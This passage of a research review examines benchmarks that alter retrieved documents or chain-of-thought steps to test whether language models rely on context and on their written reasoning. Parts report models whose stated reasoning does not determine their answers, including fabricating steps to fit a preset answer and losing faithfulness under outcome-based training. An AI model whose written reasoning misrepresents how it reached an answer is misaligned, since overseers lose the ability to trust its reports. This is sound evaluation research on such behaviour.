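When a single fact in a document is swapped, the model can still draw on its memory of the subject. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 documents on well-known subjects, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of every document, replacing everything the model might recognise with fictitious names, numbers and dates. Rules keep events in order and the numbers consistent. If a document says that nine injured and five dead make fourteen casualties,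 the new numbers must also add up. The model has to do the same reasoning on the real and fictitious versions, but it can only have learned about the real one beforehand.

On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacement, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the fictitious versions. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. Of the questions it got right in the real version, it got 5.5% wrong in the fictitious one (its conditional flip rate). The published rates also imply that it got the fictitious version right for about 44% of the questions it got wrong in the real version (its repair rate), so many of its errors depended on details of the particular version.

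Tighidet and colleagues attribute the gap to familiarity with the names and facts. Another possible cause is that some replacements left documents slightly incoherent, which would lower accuracy only on the fictitious documents. People reviewed every template, and one audit corrected 15 faulty questions, about 1.4% of the set at that point. Undetected faults could therefore explain some of a 3.4-point gap, though probably not most of it.

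Replacing only some of the names and numbers reintroduces conflict with what the model knows, because the document now makes false claims about real people and places. For six of the seven models tested this way, accuracy was lowest when 50% to 80% had been replaced, but it was less than one point higher when all had been replaced. Conflict therefore lowered accuracy only slightly more than unfamiliar content alone did. The prompt's instruction to use only the document probably limited the effect of conflict.

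Tighidet and colleagues also tested whether models fail because they recall the real answer. Their *Shortcut Rate* is meant to measure how often a wrong answer about an altered document is the right answer for the original. It was 1.0% to 3.2% on reasoning questions. Familiar names might trigger more recall, so they also ran four models on documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still only 2.0% to 3.2%.

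These percentages understate how common recall is among the failures. In the test with real names, the rate is an average over all questions, and a question the model never got wrong counts as zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 2.8% over 300 questions, with 307 wrong answers. Each question had ten versions, so the wrong answers came from at least 31 questions. If they came from exactly 31, the average rate for those questions would be about 27%. Recall would still not be the main cause of failure, but it could be much more common among the failures than 2.8%.

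*PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the real names and varies one value. A language model starts from a fact such as "the bridge at Halvery, opened in, 1911" and writes a document with a placeholder in place of the value. A program then fills the placeholder with different values of the same type, and the model being tested answers the same question for each version. If the question asks how old the bridge was in 1953, the correct answers for opening dates of 1902, 1921 and 1934 are 51, 32 and 19. A model that always answered 42, based on remembering the 1911 date, would score zero, and one that guessed would be unlikely to get all three right.

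The main experiment used three values per question and added as many as nine distracting documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.9% on the English questions, and GPT-4o scored 70.9%. In a test of Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, about 30% of questions were answered correctly for some values and wrongly for others. A test with one value per question would have recorded each of these as either a success or a failure.

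Distracting documents, as well as memory, can cause such errors. In one example, GPT-4o was asked when Mozart performed the Turkish March and gave the date of a Bobby McFerrin performance from a distracting document. The benchmark's scores do not separate mistakes like this from answers based on memory. Separating them would require running the model closed-book, without the documents, and counting the wrong answers that match its closed-book answers.

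### Binary and continuous scores

Hagström and colleagues score the use of context directly. They give a model one passage that is correct, conflicting or irrelevant, and compare its answer with the closed-book one. Their *binary context utilisation* score works as follows:

- With a relevant passage, whether true or false, the score is 1 if the model gives the answer that the passage supports, and 0 otherwise.
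- With an irrelevant passage, the score is 1 if the model keeps its closed-book answer, even if that answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

The *continuous context utilisation* score measures how far the passage moves the probability of that answer. Write *p* for the probability without the passage and *q* for the probability with it. The published examples fit this rule:

- if the probability rises, score = (*q* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*)
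- if the probability falls, score = (*q* − *p*) ÷ *p*

The score is therefore the share of the possible rise or fall in probability that took place, from −1 to 1. In one example, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B completes "The White Stripes originated in". Without a passage, it gives "Detroit" a probability of 0.52. Adding a sentence with Detroit as the answer raises the probability to 0.93, so the score is (0.93 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.85. The binary score is 1, but it would also be 1 if the sentence had no effect, because "Detroit" was already the model's answer.

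The continuous score can also detect an influence too weak to change the answer. In another example, the model judges the claim that the HPV vaccine increases the risk of cervical cancer, using a passage that doesn't settle the matter. The benchmark expects "None", for insufficient evidence. The passage raised the probability of "None" to 0.25, which gave a continuous score of 0.11. The model still answered "False", so its binary score was 0, even though the claim is false.

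For 244 of the supposedly irrelevant passages from Natural Questions (14%), at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the passage. Some of these passages probably contained the answer, and the models were penalised for using it.

Hagström and colleagues also measured how the strength of a model's memory relates to its use of conflicting passages. On CounterFact, a set of single-sentence facts, models with a stronger memory followed false sentences less (rank correlation −0.44), consistent with ClashEval's result on confidence. The correlation was 0.09 on the longer passages from Natural Questions, so the pattern does not seem to hold for every kind of document.

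### Is following a false document a mistake?

If the page on Halvery gives the false year 1921, a model that relies on it and answers 32 fails a robustness test but passes a context-faithfulness test.

The case for robustness is that users want true answers, and retrieved pages contain mistakes, jokes and outdated figures. Wu and colleagues mention Google's AI summaries, which included advice to put glue on pizza. If a model gives the correct safe dose of a drug without retrieval, it should not switch to a dose ten times higher because a retrieved document lists it.

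The argument for faithfulness to the document is that operators supply documents because the model's own knowledge is incomplete or out of date. Hagström and colleagues use invented conflicts to imitate facts that changed after training. A model may be unable to distinguish a false year from a newly corrected one, so if it overrides the first, it will probably override the second too.

Which policy gives more correct answers depends on how often the documents are wrong. ClashEval's accuracy figures give equal weight to cases where only the prior is right and cases where only the document is right. If instead 5% of documents were wrong and the model knew half the answers, regardless of whether the document was right, the document would be the correct source in 95% of cases where exactly one source is right. With the rates in the table above, GPT-4o would get 87.4% of these cases right and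 Claude Opus 88.5%, compared with 61.5% and 74.3% under equal weights. A model that copied every document would get 95% right, but it would also repeat every false dose, and one such error could matter more than many outdated answers.

The same issue affects attempts to improve the scores. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's closed-book answer with its answer given the document, and chose whichever had the higher probability relative to other answers produced the same way. This raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% but roughly quadrupled the rate at which GPT-4o kept a wrong closed-book answer. If the document were right in 95% of these cases, the change would probably lower accuracy.

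The prompt's instruction can matter more than the choice of model. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 either a strict prompt to rely only on the context or a loose one to use "reasonable judgment". GPT-4 followed documents less under the loose prompt, especially when it was confident in its prior.

Hagström and colleagues found a much larger effect with GPT-4.1 mini on false CounterFact sentences. With the default prompt, the model followed the false sentence 2.6% of the time and gave the true answer 95.3% of the time. With a prompt selected to raise the context-utilisation score, it followed the false sentence every time. The default prompt for this dataset was little more than a sentence to complete. On Natural Questions, the default prompt already told the model to answer from the context, and the selected prompt lowered the score on conflicting passages from 54.7% to 47.0%.

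Telling models to refuse when the documents are insufficient can also distort comparisons. Tan and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions more closely will refuse more often, so the test partly measures instruction-following.

A score is easiest to interpret when it is based on the prompt's instructions. Tighidet and colleagues told their models to use only the document, so counting the document's answer as correct is fair. Yang and colleagues gave no such instruction and counted the document's false answer as wrong, so their results describe what each model does by default. A low score in RAGStress may reflect a developer's deliberate choice to train the model to trust its documents, rather than an inability to recognise the error. When the prompt doesn't specify which source to follow, it is most useful to report the shares of answers that match the document, the closed-book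 answer and neither, so that readers can apply the standard that suits their own system.

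## How are reasoning steps changed, and what happens to the answer?

A model usually writes its chain of thought before its answer, so researchers can edit the chain much as they edit a retrieved document. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues made four kinds of edit, and most later tests are variations on them.

| Edit | Procedure | Result in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation | Cut the chain after each sentence in turn and ask for the answer | Answers often changed on algebra problems and rarely on school science |
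| Mistake insertion | Make one sentence false and let the model rewrite the rest | Tasks ranked in nearly the same order |
| Paraphrase | Reword the beginning and let the model rewrite the rest | Accuracy hardly changed |
| Filler | Replace the whole chain with rows of dots | Accuracy was no better than with no reasoning |

The paraphrases test whether useful information is hidden in the model's choice of words, and the dots test whether having more text to process helps by itself. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning of the reasoning because the last steps nearly always contain the answer.

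They summarised the truncation results with a score called the *area over the curve*. The curve plots how often the answer matches the original against the share of the chain that the model received.

area over the curve = 1 − area under the curve

Suppose a model with four-step chains gives its original answer 40% of the time with no steps, 50% with one, 60% with two, 80% with three and 100% with all four. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.65 under the curve and 0.35 over it. A model that never changes its answer has an area of 0 over the curve. For mistake insertion, the horizontal axis is the position of the mistake.

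Truncation scores ranged from 0.02 on easy science questions to 0.44 on algebra, and mistake scores from 0.07 to 0.52. Both scores count every changed answer, including wrong answers that became right, so they are not conditional flip rates. Some changes after a mistake may be random, because the model rewrote the rest of the chain at temperature 0.8.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the chains averaged four sentences and the model predates reasoning models. However, one result recurs in later work. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning before answering changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the larger model could often answer without the reasoning.

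*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) still uses the filler test, which removes every reasoning step at once. It replaces the chain with a single ellipsis and calls the chain faithful if the answer changes. Removing one step at a time has the same weakness as removing one document, because another step may contain the same information.

### Answering at once or continuing

After altering a step, a researcher can ask for the answer immediately or let the model continue reasoning. Suppose the altered step is "the bridge opened in 1921". If the researcher adds "The answer is" right after it, the model has no chance to write a correction. If the model continues reasoning, it may write that the page gives 1911 and then answer 42.

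*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses immediate answers. It measures the model's confidence as the margin between its score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one, and then computes

confidence loss = (margin with clean chain − margin with altered chain) ÷ |margin with clean chain|

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, altering a step reduced Gemma-2-9B's confidence margin by 61.5%. When Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, let the same model continue from altered steps on GSM8K, only 3.9% of its answers were wrong. The two figures measure different things, because a margin can shrink a lot without changing the answer. In the margin measurement, the chain also stops at the altered step, so the 61.5% loss includes the effect of missing later steps.

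*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison. Reasoning models write a long "thinking draft", then often a short explanation, then the answer. Xiong and colleagues ended the draft with an unsupported statement that a wrong option was correct. They then either made the model answer immediately or let it write its explanation first.

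On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its outputs) gave the planted answer 76.8% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but only 23.1% of the time when it explained first. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the rates were 40.5% and 17.4%. QwQ-32B was an exception, giving the planted answer less often when it answered immediately (11.7%) than when it explained first (17.3%). For most of these models, measuring only immediate answers would greatly overstate how often they give the planted answer in normal use.

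### The continuation test

Jia and Mu gave Gemma-2-9B questions from GSM8K, the MMLU exam and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. None of these benchmarks comes with retrieved documents. The test works as follows:

1. Keep only questions that the model answered correctly in at least three steps. This left 7,691 of 11,390.
2. Alter one step about 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through the chain.
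3. Delete everything after that step and let the model continue.
4. Compare the new answer with the correct one and classify what the model did.

On GSM8K, the edits changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On the other benchmarks, they asserted a wrong answer confidently, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, added a false analogy or contradicted a premise.

In one example, someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more. The altered step says that she buys 7, for a total of 12. There are three possible outcomes:

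- **Silent bypass:** the model writes that she has 8 apples and does not mention the 7.
- **Self-correction:** the model points out that the problem says 3, not 7, and reaches 8.
- **Error propagation:** the model writes that she has 12 apples.

| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Self-correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Silent bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |
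| Accuracy before editing | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |

In practice, error propagation includes any wrong final answer, so it is a conditional flip rate with the intact chain as the baseline. A wrong answer after an edit doesn't prove that the model used the false step. None of the seven kinds of edit was a harmless control.

Jia and Mu measured what share of the words introduced by the edit reappeared in the continuation, as a sign that the model had used them. On GSM8K, 37.6% reappeared after error propagation and 27.4% after silent bypass. On BBH, only 1.7% and 0.8% did, which is weak evidence that the model took up the false content.

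Error propagation was higher for earlier edits across all three benchmarks: 33.5% for early edits, 27.4% for middle ones and 22.5% for late ones. This is partly because an early edit leaves more steps for the model to write, but when three or four steps remained, error propagation was lower for middle edits than for late ones.

### Difficulty or the kind of edit?

Error propagation rises as accuracy falls, which suggests that models depend more on their written steps when questions are hard. But the edits changed numbers in GSM8K and text in the harder benchmarks, so the kind of edit could also explain the difference.

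Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations. For GSM8K, they wrote text edits that stated a wrong number, and they made number edits on some harder tasks. Multistep arithmetic, one of the BBH tasks, is the closest match to GSM8K.

| Error propagation | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number edits | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text edits | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Error propagation was about 16 times as high on the harder task as on the easier one with number edits, and about three times as high with text edits. The kind of edit matters on multistep arithmetic, where number edits raised the rate by 46 points, probably because they corrupt the calculation itself. On BBH tasks about Boolean logic and counting objects, number edits did slightly less harm than text edits.

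Jia and Mu also fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations, in which difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%. These figures understate the importance of the edit because the regression treats multistep arithmetic as a separate, highest level of difficulty. That level contains only number edits, so any extra harm they did there counts as an effect of difficulty. If multistep arithmetic is merged with the rest of BBH, difficulty still accounts for 97.1%, but only 1,946 of the continuations had number edits on harder tasks.

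Error propagation on multistep arithmetic was similar whether the edit added 1 to a number (68.1%) or doubled it (66.4%). In ClashEval, by contrast, models followed a document less often as its false value moved further from the truth.

Jia and Mu consider the differences between MMLU subjects their cleanest evidence, because every subject has the same question format and the same kinds of edit. Error propagation was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where the model was 93% accurate, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it was 36% accurate. Lucky guesses could account for much of this gap. For four options and 36% accuracy, the guessing formula used earlier implies that about 59% of the correct answers were lucky. If every edit made the model guess again on those questions, this would produce a flip rate of 44% in college mathematics and 2% in psychology.

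### Why the judge matters for some outcomes

In many cases, a language model judged whether a continuation was silent bypass or self-correction. Jia and Mu tried four versions of the judge's instructions on the 15,336 continuations that had not been classed as error propagation. The share labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the version.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a correction. In one case, a step was altered so that "not true" evaluates to true. The model continues with the correct value, false, and never mentions the mistake. Under the instructions for the main results, this counts as self-correction, but two human annotators called it silent bypass.

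The error propagation rate is the same under all four versions because it depends on whether the final answer is wrong, which the judge was not asked to reconsider. The annotators labelled 500 continuations and always agreed with each other on whether error propagation had occurred. Their agreed labels matched the published ones in 96.2% of cases on whether errors propagated, but in only 76.0% when bypass and correction also had to be separated. Most of the mismatches were continuations with a published label of self-correction that the annotators labelled as bypass.

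BBH's error propagation rate of 40.9% may be too high, even if it is stable. The annotators found that 14 of 35 BBH continuations labelled as error propagation had the right answer. In most of these, the program that extracted the answer had picked up a stray letter "A". If the same share is mislabelled throughout BBH, the true rate is about 25%, barely above MMLU's 22.3%. The 64.5% rate for number edits on multistep arithmetic is probably more accurate, because a program can compare whole numbers more reliably.

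### Do reasoning models recover?

Jia and Mu repeated their test on two other models:

| Error propagation | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The DeepSeek reasoning model followed far fewer errors than Llama, even though it was less accurate on GSM8K and BBH. However, Jia and Mu edited the steps it writes after its thinking, when it may already have worked out the answer.

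Von Recum and colleagues edited reasoning models' thinking directly and also found that the models usually recover. After most of the seven kinds of edit, the models still solved nearly every problem in at least five of eight attempts. The strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, separated by some of the models' own reasoning. However, the problems were fairly easy, since even a model with 1.5 billion parameters had solved them all.

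Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, unlike in the 2023 tests. Von Recum and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". In unaltered chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. After a paraphrase, this fell to 7.6%, even in the text the model then wrote itself. The other edits briefly increased doubt.

Adding "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems tested whether doubt helps. This raised the share of problems passing the test by 20.5 points when the edit had started an unrelated line of reasoning early in the chain. The gain was about one point for an early false step or false fact and 3.0 points for an early paraphrase. Doubt therefore seems to help the model return to the question, but these results only modestly support the claim that it explains the damage from paraphrasing.

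Recovery mostly depended on the model that continued the chain. QwQ-32B had a pass rate of 97% to 99% whichever of three models had started the reasoning, while the smallest model had a pass rate of 65% to 68%. Recovering from an inserted Wikipedia paragraph made the chain 54% longer for a 14-billion-parameter model and 665% longer for the smallest one.

### Measuring faithfulness instead of accuracy

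A model that ignores a false step and gets the right answer is robust, but its written reasoning did not determine its answer. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, measure this second property. OpenAI's o3 wrote flawed reasoning that led to a specific wrong answer for each of 7,186 questions. Han and colleagues placed it at the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue. The model counts as faithful on a question if it meets two conditions:

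- **Stance consistency:** the reasoning, explanation and final answer support the same conclusion, or the model explicitly justifies any change. This must hold both with and without the planted reasoning.
- **Causal influence:** the planted reasoning changes the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its final answer.

Xiong and colleagues use a different rule for steps inserted into a thinking draft. These steps restate the multiple-choice options incorrectly, for example by moving each option to a different letter. The model's conclusion should change to match if the model goes along with the change, and stay the same if it explicitly rejects the change.

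The table shows how each study would score a model that was right before the edit.

| Response to the false reasoning | von Recum and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows it to the planted answer | Failure | Faithful | Faithful |
| Returns to the original answer without comment | Success | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| Explains the error and returns to the original answer | Success | Unfaithful | Faithful |

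A model that openly corrects false reasoning fails under the RFEval formula because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. This is a serious weakness in the formula if the aim is to test whether the written reasoning can be trusted, since the model has read the false reasoning and explained why it is wrong.

RFEval also selects questions differently. It requires the model's original reasoning to support a different answer from the planted reasoning, but it doesn't require the original answer to be correct. If the right answer is A and the planted reasoning supports B, a question where the model first chose C still counts. The score therefore covers some reasoning behind wrong answers, which is left out of tests limited to questions the model first answered correctly. For the same reason, the unfaithfulness rate is not the share of correct answers lost.

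This does not fully separate the measure from accuracy. On true-or-false questions, which Han and colleagues used for logic, tables and paper reviews, the planted reasoning supports the wrong option. A model that disagrees with it must therefore choose the right option or say that it doesn't know, so the selection rule comes close to requiring a correct baseline answer. The models are also still tested on different sets of questions, since between 54% and 92% of items meet the requirement, depending on the model.

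Across 12 open models, 49.7% of the tested outputs were unfaithful, most often because they were inconsistent after the planted reasoning. Qwen3-32B was faithful on 73.3% of questions and gpt-oss-120b on 27.5%, but these figures do not show that Qwen resisted errors better. After adjusting for model and task, Han and colleagues found little correlation between faithfulness and accuracy (0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.31).

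Several RFEval tasks include something to read:

| Task | Text supplied | Average faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context understanding | A paragraph of biomedical research | 51.7% |
| Table reasoning | A table from a scientific paper | 57.9% |
| Paper review | A research paper | 58.0% |
| Legal decisions | The circumstances of a case | 70.2% |
| Logical reasoning | A set of premises | 58.3% |
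| Mathematics | The problem only | 28.1% |
| Code generation | The problem only | 24.2% |

The biomedical questions are the closest to RAG, though the researchers supplied the paragraph directly and didn't alter it. Han and colleagues suggest that the mathematics and code scores are lower because a model must repair an error in those subjects to finish the problem, and often does so without comment. The lower scores therefore don't show that having a passage makes reasoning more faithful. Neither von Recum and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues used questions with passages.

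The models Xiong and colleagues tested met the standard for inserted steps between 45.5% and 58.1% of the time on GPQA, and between 49.2% and 68.2% of the time on simpler factual questions. They did better when the inserted step began with "Wait" and announced a revision. For QwQ-32B, presenting the change of letters as a revision raised the rate on GPQA from 40.4% to 68.8%. But the announcement also described the new options as "a reliable external correction", so the models may have responded to its claim of authority more than to its form.

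### Training for correct answers

Developers often train reasoning models with *reinforcement learning*, rewarding correct final answers. This can make the answer depend less on the written reasoning. Han and colleagues compared two models before and after such training. Faithfulness fell from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Some of this fall could come from the models learning to correct errors openly, which RFEval gives no credit for.

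Xiong and colleagues found a similar difference between a distilled 32-billion-parameter model and a version trained further with reinforcement learning. On GPQA, averaged over their tests, the further-trained version gave the answer planted at the end of its draft in 29.9% of cases, compared with 40.8% for the distilled model. Its score for inserted steps was nearly the same (55.9%, compared with 57.8%). They note that ignoring a false conclusion can improve accuracy, particularly when the earlier reasoning was sound.

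*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tested Qwen2.5 models on reasoning puzzles. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy but did not reliably increase the reasoning's effect on the answer. The models improved on both measures when training also rewarded this effect and reasoning from which a separate verifier could work out the answer. Their accuracy matched that of models trained without these two added rewards.

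## Do these tests detect reasoning, or the answer written in it?

Worked solutions often end with a line such as "The answer is 42". If a researcher alters the end of such a solution and the model's answer changes, the model may have followed the altered reasoning or just copied the altered last line. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) argues that many of these tests mostly detect where the answer is written rather than where it is computed.

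### Removing the answer line

Garcia gave models the reference solutions that come with GSM8K and asked for the final answer. The main experiment works as follows:

1. Split each solution into a first, middle and last third.
2. Corrupt the steps in one third, for example by adding 1 to numbers or turning "plus" into "minus".
3. Give the model the question and the whole solution, and record its answer. Do the same for the other two thirds.
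4. Replace the line "The answer is ..." with a sentence that contains no answer, leave the reasoning as it was, and repeat the test.
5. Ask each question with no solution at all.

| Qwen 2.5-3B, accuracy | Intact | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Last third corrupted | Question only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With answer line | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |
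| Without answer line | 96.0% | 94.3% | 89.7% | 92.0% | 6.0% |

Corrupting the last third lowered the score by 76 points with the answer line present and by 4 points without it. The corruption adds 1 to every number, including the answer itself (42 becomes 43, for instance), so most of the 76-point drop probably comes from the model copying the changed answer.

The accuracies in the first row come from a subset of 100 questions, although Garcia presents this as a comparison on 300 matched questions. The interval for the drop (67 to 84 points) is also as wide as 100 questions would give. The contrast is too large for this to matter much. Garcia's 19-fold reduction is a ratio of accuracy drops, in which wrong answers that became right offset correct answers that became wrong. Without the answer line, 18 of 288 correct answers became wrong, a conditional flip rate of 6.3%, and 6 wrong answers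 became right. With the line, the conditional flip rate was at least 76 of 97, or 78%, about 12.5 times as high.

A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the loss fell from 63 points to 3. Phi-3-mini's results are harder to interpret. It gave the right answer only 34% of the time when the solution ended with the correct answer, but 90% when a neutral sentence replaced that line. Garcia suggests that the answer text sometimes overrode the reasoning, but that cannot explain the errors, because the text was correct. A formatting problem is more likely, since several models in the study often put a minus sign in front of the right number.

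Garcia also tested 60 synthetic problems whose solutions have no answer line. The early steps identify the quantities that later steps use. Corrupting the first third cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third lowered it by 10 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Because the first third contains the quantities rather than the answer, the result suggests that corruption tests can detect necessary work when there is no answer line to copy. Garcia instead counts it as evidence that sensitivity follows the location of the answer.

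### Correct reasoning with a wrong last line

A more direct test leaves the reasoning intact and changes only the last line. For the bridge at Halvery, the solution would read "1953 minus 1911 is 42. The answer is 43." A model that answers 43 has followed the last line instead of the subtraction. The table covers the runs that used the same 100 GSM8K questions and the same wording.

| Model | Followed the wrong line | Gave the right answer |
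| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 59% | 41% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

The tendency nearly disappears between 7 and 32 billion parameters in the Qwen 2.5 family. Garcia often gives the 7B rate as 100%, but that figure comes from a version of the test with a more forceful wrong line, and it was calculated ignoring minus signs. When only exact matches are counted, the rate in that version was 30%, although the model never gave the right answer.

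Factors other than size also matter. The newer Qwen3-14B followed the more forceful line 48% of the time, compared with 17.5% for Qwen 2.5-14B. Instruction tuning does not seem to cause the effect, since the base version of Qwen 2.5-7B followed the line more often (90%) than the instruction-tuned version (59%).

Garcia then varied the reasoning and the last line separately:

| Qwen 2.5-3B, accuracy | Correct last line | Wrong last line |
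| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Garcia concludes that the last line matters far more than the reasoning, citing the small difference between 100% and 95%. But that difference shows the effect of reasoning when the model can copy the right answer from the last line. When the last line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points, and by 31 points for Qwen3-8B. The models therefore used both sources, and the reasoning mattered most when the last line was wrong.

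The position of the wrong answer matters too. When Garcia moved it from the last line to a header above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time.

Qwen 2.5-3B seems to work towards the answer as it writes its own solution, even though it may copy the final line when it reads a finished one. Garcia had the model write solutions to 200 problems and interrupted it after each step to ask for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% after the full solution.

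### The question-only control

A model may also ignore a corrupted solution because it never needed one. Write *A* for accuracy with the intact chain, *A*₀ for accuracy with the question only, and *A*ₚ for accuracy after corrupting position *p*. Garcia's control compares two differences:

chain gap = *A* − *A*₀

position drop = *A* − *A*ₚ

The position drop counts as evidence about the reasoning only if the chain gap is reliably above zero.

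Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly with no chain, and keeps those answers whatever the chain contains. It answers 190 correctly with intact chains and 184 after someone corrupts the first third of each chain. The corruption flips only 6 of the 190 correct answers (3.2%), which makes the first third look irrelevant, but those 6 are among just 10 for which the model needed the chain, a flip rate of 60%.

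Garcia proposes three checks for any corruption study:

- **Question-only control:** show that accuracy with the chain is significantly higher than accuracy without it (p < 0.05 on a paired test).
- **Format:** report where the chain states its final answer. If it is always in the same place, rerun the test with the answer removed.
- **All positions:** corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report every result.

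The question-only check is too lenient as stated. In the example, the chain helps on 10 questions and hurts on none, which gives p = 0.002. The study would therefore pass even though the model can answer 90% of the questions without the chain. It would be more useful to report the flip rate separately for questions the model gets wrong without the chain. Garcia does this for Qwen 2.5-32B, which answered 30 of 100 questions correctly without a chain. On the other 70, it followed the wrong last line 1.4% of the time, so its resistance does not come from questions it could already answer.

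### Where the criticism applies

Garcia tested only open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on reasoning chains that mostly end in a fixed phrase. The Qwen 2.5 results suggest that much larger models may copy less, but the study cannot establish this. Many chains have no separate answer line, or state the answer several times.

In most of the experiments, the models read a finished solution that someone else had written. Garcia checked whether this mattered by having Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions, keeping the 147 correct ones and adding a wrong last line to each. The model followed that line 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the supplied solutions. So who wrote the steps made little difference, but the model was still reading a finished text in both cases.

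The continuation test described earlier avoids most of the problem, because the researcher deletes everything after the altered step, including the answer line. Garcia reports that a rerun of Lanham and colleagues' protocol reverses their conclusion about which steps matter. But the rerun corrupts finished chains, while the original mistake test was a continuation test. The rerun therefore does not show that the original mistake scores came from copying the written answer.

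A remaining weakness is that some of Jia and Mu's edits assert a wrong answer, which puts an answer back into the reasoning chain. On GSM8K, however, these edits did only slightly more harm than edits that changed numbers.

The larger difficulty is choosing the right question-only control. Garcia's control requires an immediate answer, and Qwen 2.5-3B gets 6% of the problems right, compared with about half when it can write its own reasoning. A model in a continuation test can also write reasoning, and it has already solved every question in the baseline-correct set that way. It can start again from the question after a false step, so a low flip rate does not show that the original step was unnecessary. A continuation study needs both controls, one with an immediate answer and one with free reasoning.

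### Models that notice the change

A test may also mislead if the model notices that something is wrong and changes how it reaches the answer. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* tested whether four large open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.2, could tell when their reasoning had been altered. Half the chains had been altered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the prompt warned that the chain might have been altered, the models did only modestly better than chance, and the difference was often not significant. Without a warning, they did no better than chance.

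The models often failed to detect even the deletion of the second half of a chain. They detected changes to another model's chain about as well as changes to their own, so they probably relied on general signs that something was odd. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of the MMLU-Pro chains, but they located a paraphrased or deleted step less than 10% of the time.

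This is reassuring about models recognising a test, but less so about false steps, because a model can notice an arithmetic error without suspecting that anyone put it there. The study also did not deliberately make any step false. It inserted irrelevant text, deleted or paraphrased steps, or swapped in another model's chain.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, found that this happens often. They had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers step by step, changed a number in one step and let the model continue. Of 60 continuations labelled by hand:

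- 73.3% openly corrected the error, for example by writing "Wait" and redoing the sum.
- 13.3% carried on with the error but then gave the right answer anyway.
- 10.0% added an unnecessary step that made the false number fit the right answer.
- 3.3% followed the error to a wrong answer.

The second and third patterns suggest that the model already had the answer from somewhere other than the written steps. Open correction is ambiguous, because the model may have recalculated the step or may have detected that the step did not lead to an answer it already had. In either case, the model may behave differently after the edit than it would have without one.

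### Different interventions on the same step

Kang and colleagues tested this possibility by changing the same step in two ways. In one version, they changed a digit in the text. In the other, they left the text alone and intervened inside the model, which processes text through a stack of layers that each transform the numbers representing it. At a chosen layer, they replaced those numbers with the ones the altered text would have produced.

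For the step Kang and colleagues studied most closely, changing the number in the text usually left the model's next sum unchanged, which suggests that the model did not depend on that number. Substituting the number in the middle layers (5 to 19) usually changed the sum to match, which suggests that the model did depend on it. The researchers think that the early layers detect the inconsistency and steer later processing away from the false number. This explanation fits the results, but the results come from one narrow task on which the model might not need written steps.

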